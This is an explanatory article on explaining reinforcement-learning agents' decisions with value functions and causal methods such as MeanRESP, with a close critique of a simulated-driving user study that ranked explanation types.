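# Do people prefer explanations of reinforcement-learning agents that draw on the value function? The evidence from user studies

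## Value functions and the explanations made from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting rewards. The agent might steer a car, guide a robot through a building or play a game. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over the whole series, which often means taking an unrewarding action now to gain more later. Someone watching may therefore wonder why a car leaves a good lane or a robot takes the long way round a wall.

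Designers can explain an agent's action by citing the present situation, the rewards, the likelihood of different results, or the agent's value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation onward. The most direct evidence on which of these people prefer comes from one experiment with a simulated car. Participants ranked explanations that named future states above those that named rewards or probabilities. Compared with explanations that named present facts, those naming future states ranked equally on one way of counting and lower on another. Other studies provide less direct evidence because they compared different things and often measured something other than preference.

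Many early methods for explaining AI systems dealt with single decisions, such as classifying a picture, and identified the features that influenced the result. Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), argue that this is inadequate for sequences of decisions. A list of influential features may account for the choice of an action, but it doesn't show a user how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. The value function summarizes this long-term information, though ordinary people may or may not want to hear about it.

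### The decision problem and its values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the lane, the speed and the gap to the next vehicle, each of which is a state factor. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after an action. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away.

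A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Researchers compare policies using two value functions, for which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions. The state value, V(s), is the expected discounted total reward from state s onward when the agent follows the policy. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected discounted total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The expected total is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

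In an invented example, a car comes up behind a slow truck on a motorway, and the lane to its left is empty. The car can change lane or stay behind the truck. Changing lane brings an immediate reward of −1, a small penalty for the manoeuvre. It then leads with probability 0.9 to a state worth 10, a clear road at full speed, and with probability 0.1 to a state worth −5, in which a faster car closes in from behind and forces hard braking. Staying brings a reward of 0 and always leads to a state worth 6, a slow but uneventful drive behind the truck. The discount factor is 0.9.

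The value of changing lane is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5)). The bracket equals 8.5, which the discount reduces to 7.65 and the penalty to 6.65. The value of staying is 0 + 0.9 × 6, or 5.40, so the car changes lane.

Staying in lane has the higher immediate reward, 0 compared with −1 for changing lane. Only the value of the future states favours changing lane, and its effect depends on the discount factor, which sets how heavily the agent weights future rewards. If the discount factor were below 0.4, the car would stay in its lane.

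The figures 10, −5 and 6 are themselves state values, and each of them comes from the same kind of calculation one step further on. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, the work that contains the car experiment, write the general rule for the best possible policy as the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

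Here s′ is a possible next state, T is the chance of reaching it, R is the reward on the way, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Everything to the right of "max" is the action value Q(s,a), so the value of a state is the value of the best action available in it. In the example, V(s) for the car behind the truck is 6.65. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of each state depends on the values of the states that may follow, so distant rewards affect the present decision. Once the agent has the values, its policy is to take the action with the highest Q.

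An agent that has the full MDP can calculate these numbers by solving the equation. Otherwise, it can estimate Q from experience, as in Q-learning. Suppose the car's estimate for changing lane is 6.00. It changes lane, incurs the penalty of 1 and reaches the clear road, so this attempt was worth −1 + 0.9 × 10, or 8.00. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 6.00 to 8.00, which gives 6.20. If the attempt had ended in hard braking, it would have been worth −5.50, and the estimate would have dropped to 4.85. With enough attempts and a shrinking learning rate, the estimate settles at 6.65.

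How an agent gets its policy determines what information a designer can use to explain it. Nashed and colleagues point out that a neural network trained to pick actions does not explicitly represent the rewards and transition probabilities that an explanation might cite. The car in their experiment followed a policy that the researchers had computed in advance from a complete MDP, so it had not learned by trial and error. Its states, rewards and values still mean the same things as those of an agent that had.

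### One lane change, six explanations

In these studies, an "explanan" (plural "explanans") is a piece of information cited as a reason. Nashed and colleagues sort explanations by the part of the MDP that supplies the explanans. F-type explanations cite factors of the present state, R-type cite rewards, T-type cite transition probabilities, and V-type cite future states and their values.

The table applies this classification to the invented lane change. It also includes the bare action values and a statement of the policy rule, which fall outside the four types.

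| Format | What a passenger might hear | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| F-type | The car changed lane because a slow truck was ahead and the left lane was empty. | What about the present situation led to this? |
| R-type | The car changed lane because driving at full speed earns a high reward. | What does the agent earn reward for? |
| T-type | The car changed lane because doing so leads to a clear road nine times in ten. | How reliable is the action? |
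| V-type | The car changed lane because it would soon have a clear road ahead. | Where is the action heading? |
| Action values | Changing lane is worth 6.65 and staying is worth 5.40. | Which action scores higher, and by how much? |
| Policy rule | The car changes lane whenever a slow vehicle is ahead and the next lane is empty. | What does the car do in situations like this? |

All six are true of the same decision, yet a passenger would come away from each with a different piece of it.

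The F-type sentence singles out facts that made a difference. If the truck were gone and nothing else changed, including the car's policy, the car would stay in its lane. The sentence omits why trucks matter, but listeners fill that in without noticing because they know why a driver pulls out from behind a truck. They might not be able to do the same when the sentence is about an unfamiliar machine in a warehouse.

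Rewards are awkward to use as a reason here because the car's only immediate reward is the penalty for changing lane, which counts against what it did. To give a sensible R-type explanation, the designer has to cite later rewards, which are already included in the figure of 10. The listener then learns what the agent is trying to get, but not how likely it is to get it or how long it will take.

The T-type sentence has the opposite gap. It gives a 0.9 chance of a good result, but whether that is high enough depends on what happens otherwise and on what the car gives up by not staying. With the values above, the car would stay once the chance of the bad result passed about 0.19, a threshold that nobody could work out from the 0.9 alone.

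The V-type sentence describes a destination to the passenger. It omits the one-in-ten chance of hard braking and the alternative of staying, which was a decent option because it leads to a state worth 6. It also doesn't include any state's value. In Nashed and colleagues' experiment, the values helped determine which future states to mention, and the sentence then described those states using ordinary state factors that might or might not hold when the agent acted.

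The bare action values cover both the chosen action and its alternative, and they combine all the rewards, probabilities and delays that bear on the decision. But combining these into a single number hides the details a user could act on. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that goes down around a wall when its user expected it to go up. An explanation that going down has a higher expected utility would be correct, but the user can hardly act on it. If the user learns that the upper route passes close to some stairs, they can block off the stairs. The size of the values is not much help either. If every reward in the lane-change problem were multiplied by 100, the values would be 665 and 540, but the car would behave exactly as before.

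Of the six, a policy rule is the most useful for someone who wants to predict what the car will do next time, at least while the rule is short, but it gives no reason for the rule. It can look almost identical to an F-type explanation, since both mention the truck and the empty lane, but the F-type explanation accounts for one action, while the rule covers a whole class of situations. For a real agent with thousands of states, a one-sentence rule will usually be a simplification.

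These differences reflect two kinds of counterfactual. An F-type explanation, as Nashed and colleagues describe it, changes the agent's state and leaves the workings of the world as they are, while an R-type or T-type explanation keeps the state and changes the rewards or the probabilities. Both are worded with "because". None of these explanations can give a reason for the outcome. If the car changes lane and ends up braking hard, they explain why it took the risk but not why the risk turned out badly.

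A small test case from Nashed and colleagues suggests that the four types can give reasons that have little in common, even for the same action. A robot in a grid heads for one of four goals, risks breaking down on the way, and goes left at a certain junction. The researchers used their method to explain this move in three ways, with the same rewards in the grid each time. When the method considered only rewards as possible causes, it picked out the rewards at goals 1 and 3. When it considered only transition probabilities, it picked out the probabilities of where the robot ends up after going left and after going right. When it searched for influential future states, it picked out the route to goal 1, worth 80, even though the most likely result of going left was a route to goal 2, worth −50.

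### Showing values, choosing with them and putting them into words

The phrase "value-function-based explanation" covers displaying the values, using them to select what people see, and putting them into words as an expected outcome.

Explanations can show values as plain numbers, such as 6.65 and 5.40 on a dashboard, or as a picture. Alabdulkarim and colleagues draw a heat map that colours each position in a grid by the highest action value the agent has learned there, so that a viewer can see which regions it will favour. Reward decomposition splits an action value into one part for each kind of reward and usually shows the parts as bars.

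The value function's role is less visible when it is used to select what people see. Suppose a designer has room to show a passenger one clip from an hour of driving. In the lane-change example, the gap between the two action values is 1.25. At another moment the gap might be 0.05, meaning that the choice hardly mattered. A program that picks the clip with the largest gap would pick the lane change, and the passenger would watch it without learning that a value function was involved. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports two user studies with a similar kind of selection, in which the "important" states differed between agents because the agents' action values differed.

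Values are hard to put into words because a single number does not show the reasons behind it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues therefore train an extra model for each source of reward while the agent is learning. Each model is trained on the absolute value of the rewards from its source, so it learns how strongly that source bears on each state and action. When a user asks why the robot did not go up, the system simulates both routes, compares the average influence of each source along them, and turns the differences into a sentence. In their example, the sentence is about the danger of falling down the stairs. Its content comes from the extra models because the agent's own Q combines the stairs and the goal into one number.

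A finding about one of these uses is little evidence about the others. Suppose passengers prefer "because it would soon have a clear road ahead" to "because a slow truck was ahead". This supports telling people where the car is heading. But the passengers never saw the values behind the explanation, so the result gives no reason to think they would like to see 6.65 and 5.40 on a screen. Similarly, if a chart of action values baffles people, the chart may be at fault, and the same values might still be good for choosing which clips to show.

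Worded explanations can also differ in more than their use of the value function. If people prefer the sentence about the stairs to a statement that one action has the higher expected utility, the reason could be the everyday language, the mention of a particular danger, or the comparison with the route the user had in mind. An experimenter would have to keep these other features the same to attribute the preference to the value function.

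In the car experiment, values helped select the future states used in the V-type explanations. Participants read descriptions of those states, but not how good the states were. The experiment therefore provides evidence about explanations that describe future states, but not about showing people the values themselves.

### What the studies measure

People show a preference when they rank, choose or rate one explanation above another, and understanding when they can complete a task that requires knowing how the agent behaves. The studies use four kinds of measurement, and the results can depend on which kind the researchers chose.

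In a ranking task, participants put several explanations of the same event in order. Nashed and colleagues showed seven explanations after each driving clip and asked participants to rank them without ties. This makes people compare the alternatives directly, which a claim about preference requires. However, a ranking doesn't show how much better one explanation is than another. The first may be far better than the second or barely better, and someone who found all seven useless would still have to put one at the top. Participants were also asked how well each explanation would "help someone understand the behavior of the vehicle". They were therefore guessing what would be useful to another person, which may differ from what they would like to hear while sitting in the car.

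The simplest form of ranking asks people to choose between two explanations. The question is easy to answer and the results are easy to report. If 70 people in 100 pick A, we know that most of the group preferred it, but not how strongly, or how A would compare with a third option. The two explanations also tend to differ in several ways at once. If A is a short sentence and B is a chart with numbers, people may pick A for reasons unrelated to the value function.

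Participants rate an explanation on a scale, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7. Unlike a ranking, ratings can show that every option was good, or that none was. But people use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3. This matters most when separate groups rate separate explanations, because a difference in average ratings may partly reflect who was in each group. This design also measures preference less directly, because a participant who has seen only one explanation can report being satisfied with it without knowing what the alternatives were.

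An understanding score comes from a task with right and wrong answers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, participants saw an explanation of an agent's behaviour and then predicted which of two reward components the agent favoured. They also rated their agreement with statements about the explanation on a 7-point scale. The understanding score does not depend on whether participants enjoyed the explanation, so it cannot show that they preferred it.

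Such a score also measures different things depending on the test. If passengers in the invented car are asked what it will do the next time it meets a slow truck beside an empty lane, those who heard the policy rule should do well. If they are asked whether the car puts speed ahead of avoiding lane changes, the reward explanation would prepare them better. They could also be asked what happens if the chance of hard braking doubles to 0.2. The value of changing lane would fall to 5.30, just under the 5.40 for staying, so the car would not move over. Passengers who had heard only one of the six explanations, whichever one it was, would have to guess. A high score therefore shows that an explanation suited the task, and a different explanation might have scored higher on another task.

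The way participants were assigned to explanations also limits the conclusions. In the first of the two studies in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, each participant saw only one of four types of explanation. This prevented learning from one type from affecting answers about another, but differences between participants added noise, and nobody could be asked which type they preferred. In the second study, each participant saw a different, randomly assigned type with each agent. Participants could therefore compare types, but practice with earlier agents may have affected their answers about later ones.

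"Understanding" can refer to what people report about themselves or to what a test shows. In a second experiment, Nashed and colleagues asked people to rate on a 5-point scale how an explanation had affected their understanding of the car. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood it. The researchers left tests of people's mental models, and of how well people could work alongside the car, to future studies.

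## How the explanations in the main comparison were computed

Participants ranked seven explanations after each driving clip. Nashed and colleagues generated four with their own framework, one each of the F-, R-, T- and V-type, and three with other researchers' published methods. How each method selects reasons affects how the rankings should be interpreted. If an explanation mentions an irrelevant reward, people may rank it low for that reason, even if they are happy to hear about rewards in general.

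A program that explains an agent's action has to work out what the person is asking, including which action they expected instead. It then finds the causes of the agent's choice, selects the ones worth mentioning and puts them into words. Nashed and colleagues concentrate on finding the causes. They take the question as given and word the explanation by filling in a standard sentence, in which the car does something "because" of one or more reasons.

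### Turning a plan into a causal graph

A structural causal model represents a situation as a set of variables, with equations that determine some of them from others. The modeller treats some variables as context, which stays fixed, and the rest as possible causes. Nashed and colleagues give the example of a house fire. A house fire needs oxygen, but citing oxygen as the cause wouldn't help an investigator, so the modeller puts oxygen in the context.

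For an agent that plans with an MDP, the Bellman equation already specifies which quantities depend on which. Drawing an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it produces a causal graph of the agent's planning. The graph runs from distant rewards, through the values of intermediate states, to the present action.

The framework uses one graph for F-type explanations and another for the rest. The F-type graph has three layers: the state factors, the state they make up, and the action. Rewards, probabilities and the discount factor are fixed as part of the context, so the policy stays the same when the factors change. In the other graph, rewards, probabilities and values are variables, and only the discount factor is fixed. A designer who wants reasons of one type can move the other types into the context. For instance, if the transition probabilities are fixed, the method can find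 only rewards as reasons.

This second graph is exact when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. Without a limit, it contains loops, because a robot can leave a cell and return to it, so the values of two neighbouring cells may each depend on the other. Nashed and colleagues deal with the loops by cutting the graph off a chosen number of steps ahead and deleting the arrows that run from nearer states to more distant ones. This makes the analysis approximate, because it removes some of the routes by which a reward can affect the action.

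### Altering the candidate reasons

Once the graph exists, the method changes a candidate reason and checks whether the agent would still act as it did. In the invented lane-change example, removing the truck makes the car stay in its lane, so the truck is a cause.

Some causes are harder to detect because their effect appears only when another variable also changes. Suppose the car slows down whenever there is a slow truck ahead or the speed limit drops, and now both are true. Removing the truck alone makes no difference, because the lower limit would still make the car slow down. But if the limit also goes back to its old value, the car slows down with the truck there and keeps its speed without it, so the truck is a cause.

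The formal definition, from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, covers both cases. Let X be the candidate variables and W a set of other variables, called the witness set, which may be empty. X is a weak cause of the action if some change to X and W together alters the action, but the same change to W, or to any part of W, does not alter it if X keeps its actual values. X is an actual cause if it is a weak cause and no smaller part of it is also a weak cause.

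The responsibility of a cause depends on how many other variables have to change:

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

Here |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. The truck has a responsibility of 1 in the lane change, where W is empty, and 1/2 in the slowing example, where W contains the speed limit.

This formula gives the same score to a factor that would change the action if altered in almost any way and to one that would change it only at a single extreme value. The algorithm MeanRESP therefore averages over alterations. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) sets out a version for state factors that works as follows.

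1. Take a candidate set X, such as the single factor "truck ahead".
2. Choose a witness set W, beginning with the empty set and then trying sets of one variable, two variables and so on. For each W, go through every combination of values its variables can take.
3. Discard a combination if changing W, or part of it, alters the action while X keeps its actual values.
4. For each remaining combination, try every other value of X and count those that alter the action, as a share of all the values X can take.
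5. Average these shares over all the combinations of that size, counting discarded ones as zero, and divide by 1 + |W|. If the result is above zero, record X as a cause with that score and stop enlarging W.

In the lane-change example, "truck ahead" can be true or false. One of these two values, false, changes the action, so the score is 0.5. In the slowing example, the empty witness set gives zero. With the speed limit in W, removing the truck changes the action for one of the limit's two values. The shares are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, and dividing by 2 gives 0.125. The truck therefore has a much lower MeanRESP score as a reason for slowing down than as a reason for changing lane.

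These scores rank the candidate reasons, but the designer still has to decide how many to mention. The ranking also depends on choices that the theory doesn't settle. Nashed and colleagues compared two of Halpern and Pearl's definitions of cause with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for an output among its inputs. They used policies for four tasks, including a version of the driving simulator. The lists of top reasons differed by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on average. People could therefore receive different explanations of the same manoeuvre from methods that are all reasonable ways to identify its causes.

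### A robot at a junction

The robot grid shows how the method handles rewards and probabilities. The robot stands at cell (5,3), where going left takes it to (4,3) with probability 0.6 and to (4,4) with probability 0.4. Going right takes it to (6,4) with probability 0.99 and to (6,3) with probability 0.01. The rewards at goals 1 to 4 are 80, −50, −40 and 100. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step and −10 for a breakdown or a hazardous cell.

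According to Nashed and colleagues, the likelier result of going left leads to goal 2, which leaves goal 1 for the other. The robot's choice indicates the layout on the right. If going right nearly always led to goal 4, it would be worth almost 100 and the robot would take it, so the likely result there must be goal 3. Ignoring step costs, discounting, breakdowns and repairs, the two actions are worth:

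Left: 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 80 = 2

Right: 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6

The robot goes left. The table sets the published scores beside the change that would send it right according to these simplified sums.

| Scenario | What MeanRESP may alter | Causes and scores | Change that would send the robot right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rewards, with repairs earning −1 | Goal 1's reward (0.30), goal 3's reward (0.55) | Goal 1 below −21.5, or goal 3 above about 1 |
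| 6 | Rewards, with repairs earning 2 | Goal 3's reward (0.55) | The sums do not apply |
| 8 | Transition probabilities | The probabilities after going right (0.66) and left (0.56) | The 0.01 for right above 0.30, or the 0.6 for left above about 0.91 |

Goal 2 is missing from scenario 5 even though going left usually leads there. The researchers allow rewards between −100 and 100. If goal 2's reward dropped to −100, going left would still be worth −28, better than −38.6. The reward would have to fall below about −118 before the robot chose differently, so it can't be a cause by itself. Goal 1's reward starts at 80, so it can fall much further, enough to reverse the choice. Goal 4's reward is already at the maximum, and lowering it would only make going right less attractive.

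Scenario 6 changes only the reward for a repair, from −1 to 2. The robot still goes left, but the explanation no longer lists goal 1 as a reason. Because repairs now earn a positive reward, the robot heads for the service point at (3,3) and has itself repaired over and over. It never visits goal 1, so changing the reward there has no effect. Someone watching the robot turn left would see nothing wrong, but Nashed and colleagues present this as a case where an explanation can expose a badly specified objective.

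The simplified sums help readers follow the reasoning and account for which variables are causes in scenarios 5 and 8, but they don't reproduce all the scores, which come from the full model. In scenario 5, about half of the permitted values for goal 3 would reverse the decision, compared with about two-fifths for goal 1, which matches the published order. In scenario 8, only about a tenth of the possible values for the probability after going left would reverse it, far fewer than the published score of 0.56 would lead one to expect.

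An F-type explanation can cite a present fact that carries information about the future. In scenario 4 on the same grid, the robot is at (4,3), goal 2 is worth 90, and a countdown shows two steps until the robot breaks down. The robot goes left. The highest-scoring reason is the countdown, at 0.85, ahead of the robot's location at 0.68. If the robot had gone straight for goal 2, it would have broken down on the way.

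### Choosing which future states to mention

Future values don't fit this procedure well. In the lane-change example, the clear road is worth 10 because of the rewards and probabilities that follow it. If a program changed the 10 to 2 and nothing else, the numbers would no longer satisfy the Bellman equation. For V-type explanations, Nashed and colleagues therefore replace the formal definition of cause with a measure of influence. They use this measure in a beam search, which keeps only the most promising options at each step.

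When all values have the same sign, the influence of a possible next state s′ is:

I(s, s′) = |V(s′) × T(s, π(s), s′)| / |V(s)|

Here π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s. When some values are positive and others negative, the researchers use the same formula without the absolute values. In the lane change, the clear road scores 0.9 × 10 / 6.65, or about 1.35, and the hard-braking state scores 0.1 × (−5) / 6.65, or about −0.08. The clear road ranks first, so the explanation given to a passenger would mention it.

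The search scores every state that could come next and keeps the m highest. It then does the same with the successors of those states, and repeats this until it reaches a chosen horizon. With m set to three, five successors per state and a horizon of ten, it would calculate at most 150 scores, whereas an exhaustive search would follow nearly ten million paths. The program then puts the features shared by the most influential states into the explanation. If it reports only the states at the horizon, it may miss a danger that the agent avoids earlier, so Nashed and colleagues suggest saving the results from each step.

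Scenario 9 applies the search to the robot at the junction. With the simplified value of 2 for the present state, the route to goal 1 has an influence of 0.4 × 80 / 2, or 16, and the route to goal 2 has an influence of 0.6 × (−50) / 2, or −15. The search picks goal 1 because it contributes the most value. This reasonably explains why going left was worthwhile, but a listener could easily take it as a prediction that the robot will reach goal 1, when it ends up on the route to goal 2 six times in ten.

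The measure has other weaknesses. If the present state had a negative value, dividing by it would reverse the signs, and the worst future states would rank highest. The search also follows only the action that the agent took. If staying behind the truck led to the same clear road, the clear road would still rank first, even though it would not be a reason to change lane. After the first step, each score compares a state with the one just before it and does not account for how likely the agent was to get that far.

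The V-type explanations are causal in a looser sense than the framework's other three types, although Nashed and colleagues classify the whole framework as causal. The search for V-type explanations finds states that contribute heavily to the agent's expected reward, but it doesn't test whether the agent would have acted differently without them.

### The three rival methods

The competing F-type method comes from Elizalde and colleagues (2009). As Nashed and colleagues describe it, the method gives each state factor a new value and measures how much the value function's output changes. It treats the factors that produce large changes as important, even if the agent could never reach the altered state from its current one. The explanation mentions only facts about the current state, although the value function is used to select them.

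A factor can have a large effect on value without affecting the action. Suppose it is raining during the lane change, and dry weather would raise the value of the present state from 6.65 to 9.65 without changing the car's decision. Blocking the left lane would force the car to stay behind the truck and lower the value to 5.40. The rain changes the value by 3.00 and the blocked lane by 1.25, so this method would rank the rain higher as an explanation for the lane change. MeanRESP would give the rain a score of zero, because the car changes lanes in any weather.

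An example from the driving experiment shows a similar gap. When the car moved to the right, Elizalde and colleagues' method gave only one reason, that the car had been in the left lane. MeanRESP also gave this reason, and added that a collision in that lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Both are F-type explanations, but only MeanRESP's would help a passenger who wondered why the car moved. Differences like this are a plausible reason why participants preferred the framework's F-type explanations overall.

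For R-type explanations, the rival method comes from Khan and colleagues (2009). It finds states with extreme rewards and calculates how often the agent can expect to visit them. An explanation of the lane change might cite the time that the car will spend driving at full speed. The calculation is closely related to the value function. When rewards depend only on the state, the value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its expected number of discounted visits. Instead of calculating visits, MeanRESP changes a reward and checks whether the agent would choose a different action.

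Wang and colleagues (2016) developed the rival T-type method for agents that can't observe their situation fully. It reports how sure the agent is about its situation, for example 80 per cent sure that a building is safe, and how likely different events are. The car in the experiment knew its exact state, so the method could report only the likelihood of events. Nashed and colleagues say they changed the published methods as little as possible, but acknowledge that some were designed for other kinds of decision problem. They also cite research indicating that people are bad at using such numerical information, which would count against the method even if its calculations were good.

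The value function has a part in most of these methods, as the table shows.

| Explanation | How the method picks reasons | Part played by the value function |
|---|---|---|
| MeanRESP, F-type | Alters present factors and checks the action | Only in computing the policy beforehand |
| MeanRESP, R-type | Alters rewards and checks the action | Changes with each alteration and determines the new action |
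| MeanRESP, T-type | Alters probabilities and checks the action | Changes with each alteration and determines the new action |
| Beam search, V-type | Scores future states by their influence | Ranks the future states |
| Elizalde and colleagues, F-type | Alters present factors and measures the change in value | Ranks the present factors |
| Khan and colleagues, R-type | Estimates visits to states with extreme rewards | Indirect, through the rewards and visits that make it up |
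| Wang and colleagues, T-type | Reports how likely events are | None in choosing what to report |

The V-type explanations and those of Elizalde and colleagues both use the value function to choose what to mention, but they use it differently and tell people different things. If participants prefer one to the other, the use of the value function can't be the whole reason.

The experiment can compare two ways of choosing present facts, rewards or probabilities, but it has only one way of choosing the future states in V-type explanations. Nashed and colleagues cite work by Pouget and colleagues (2020), who identify the decisions that matter most by comparing an agent's runs with runs under altered policies, but they didn't include that method.

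### The cost of exact and sampled answers

The rival methods need little computation, but exact MeanRESP needs a lot because it tries so many combinations. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) give a worst-case time for state factors that grows in proportion to 2^(2n) × D, where n is the number of factors and D is the number of different states they can form. Adding a true-or-false factor multiplies this time by 8, and adding a factor with 20 possible values multiplies it by 80.

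Nashed and colleagues timed the method on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The game has up to eight state factors, and they divided each into between 2 and 20 possible values. They considered only single factors as causes, which favours the exact method. Even so, with eight factors of 20 values each, every candidate cause has about 1.8 billion possible witness settings from the other seven factors, compared with 2,187 when each factor has two values.

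Monte Carlo MeanRESP avoids this by trying a random sample of the combinations. It can't return a false cause, since a score rises above zero only when the sample contains a change that satisfies the definition, but it can miss a real one. If a cause has a true score of ρ, the chance of missing it after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)^n, so weak causes generally take more samples to find than strong ones. For a score of 0.3, this limit is about 3 per cent after ten samples. For a score of 0.05, it is about 60 per cent after ten samples and below 1 per cent after a hundred.

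Nashed and colleagues measured computing times on a laptop, averaged them over 60 trials, and report them only as curves. For two to eight factors, the time axis runs from a hundredth of a second to ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The exact method became impractical as the problem grew, while the sampled method remained efficient and accurate. The researchers counted the sampled method as finished only when its scores had settled to within a combined 0.01 of the exact ones, so an early lucky estimate couldn't make it look faster. They tested only F-type reasons, for which the policy stays fixed. R- and T-type reasons can take more computation, because changing a reward or a probability means working out the agent's plan again.

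When a single rule governs many probabilities, designers can greatly reduce the number of cases and can still get an exact answer. For example, if a robot has the same chance of slipping in every cell, the program can vary that one number and derive the entries for each cell and action from it.

Sampling can find the main reasons quickly. In another example, Nashed and colleagues trained a classifier on the voting records of members of the US Congress, with 16 votes as inputs, and used sampling to estimate which votes were most responsible for one of its outputs. After 10 samples, the method had the top two votes in the right order but only three of the top five. After 95 samples, all five matched the exact answer.

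## Two driving studies of which information people prefer

The car experiment consists of two online studies that use the same simulated highway. In the first, 189 people ranked the seven explanations from best to worst. In the second, 199 people rated explanations one at a time while imagining they were either a passenger or a driver who could take over. Only the first study compares the types of information with each other, so it is more relevant to what people prefer.

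### The ranking task

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 to 65 in the United States and Canada through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Nashed and Goldman reported in the first paper on the study, from 2022, that 49 per cent of participants were men, 46 per cent were women and 5 per cent were non-binary.

Each participant watched three short clips in random order. In each clip, a green car on a highway did something that might call for an explanation, such as moving into the left lane. The participant then ranked the seven explanations, shown in random order, by how well they would help someone understand the car. This produced 567 rankings. Each ranking compares 21 pairs of explanations, so the study collected nearly 12,000 pairwise comparisons.

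Every explanation used the same sentence template, and the researchers wrote a fixed phrase for each action and each possible reason. They used "because" even for the rival methods, which are not formally claimed to identify causes, so that no explanation would gain from a more persuasive connecting word.

This template made the F-type and V-type sentences look similar because both described lanes, gaps and speeds. In the invented lane change, a passenger might hear "because the left lane is empty" or "because the road ahead will be clear". The V-type sentences included no numbers from the value function.

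### The order of the seven explanations

The table gives the order that Nashed and colleagues found. "Framework" marks the four explanations from their own method.

| Place | Explanation | What the participant read about |
|---|---|---|
| Joint 1st | Framework, F-type | Present facts |
| Joint 1st | Framework, V-type | Future conditions |
| 3rd | Elizalde and colleagues, F-type | Present facts |
| Joint 4th | Framework, R-type | Rewards |
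| Joint 4th | Framework, T-type | Probabilities |
| 6th | Khan and colleagues, R-type | Rewards |
| 7th | Wang and colleagues, T-type | Probabilities |

Participants preferred the framework's explanations to those of a rival method for three types of information: Elizalde and colleagues' method for present facts, Khan and colleagues' for rewards, and Wang and colleagues' for probabilities. The researchers treat this as their most important result. They think people had this preference because the framework gave relevant reasons in every clip, while the rival methods sometimes gave reasons that made little sense.

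At a 2024 seminar, Nashed said that users "overwhelmingly prefer" explanations from MeanRESP, the framework's main algorithm (Baier, Keane and colleagues, *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*). Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues also call the preference strong in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making (Abstract Reprint)* (2026). The order in the table supports a narrower claim. Elizalde and colleagues' explanations, which give a present fact chosen by a rough method, ranked above the framework's own R-type and T-type explanations, which give a reward or a probability chosen by a careful method. The kind of information in an explanation therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as how a program selected it.

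The clearest result for the V-type explanation is that it ranked above the framework's R-type and T-type explanations. Each of the three had one entry in each ranking, and all used the same sentence form. Participants would rather read where the car was heading than what it earned rewards for or how likely different results were.

The order gives less support to the idea that people like explanations because a value function helped produce them. The V-type method used values to help choose the future conditions in its explanations, which tied for first. Elizalde and colleagues' method also used values, to help choose present facts by their effect on value, but its explanations came third. Participants preferred the explanations from the framework's F-type method, which chose present facts without using values.

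The same comparison isn't possible for future conditions because the study had no rival V-type method. A simpler program could mention the most likely future state and ignore its value. In the lane-change example, that state is the clear road, with a probability of 0.9, so the passenger would hear the same sentence. If such a program had ranked as high as the framework, the result would show that people like to hear about the future, but it wouldn't support choosing future states by value.

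### Four types scored from seven entries

Nashed and colleagues also used the same rankings from the same participants to rank the four types of information. F came first, V second, and R and T tied for third, so the V-type explanation fell from joint first to second.

The scoring caused the change. F, R and T each had two entries, one from the framework and one from a rival method, while V had only one. For each participant, the researchers scored each type by its highest-ranked entry. If someone ranked an F-type explanation first, an R-type second and another F-type third, F counted as first and R as second.

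Under this rule, a type with two entries has an advantage even if participants rank at random. A single entry among seven has an average place of 4, while the better of two entries has an average place of (7 + 1) / (2 + 1), or 2.67. Each of the two F-type entries and the one V-type entry is equally likely to be the highest of the three, so F beats V two times in three. When the seven places are reduced to four, V would average 3.00 and each of the other types 2.33.

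F's lead over V may therefore be an artefact. Suppose that in 100 rankings the framework's F-type explanation beats the V-type explanation 50 times and loses 50 times. In 12 of those 50 losses, Elizalde and colleagues' explanation ranks above the V-type one. Because each type is scored by its best place, those 12 rankings count as wins for F, which now leads by 62 to 38. The second entry can't turn a win for F into a loss, because it can't lower F's best place.

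The published chart of these comparisons uses a colour scale from 0.3 to 0.7, where 0.5 means that two types were equally likely to come out ahead. This suggests that no type beat another much more than 70 per cent of the time. F would be expected to beat V about 67 per cent of the time if participants had no preferences, so even a 70 per cent win rate for F over V would be little evidence of what people like.

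Other ways of scoring would give different answers. If only the framework's own entries counted, F and V would tie, as they did in the ranking of methods. If each type were scored by the average place of its entries, V would probably lead, because its one entry did as well as F's better entry and better than F's weaker one. Nothing in the study makes a type's better entry a fairer measure than the average.

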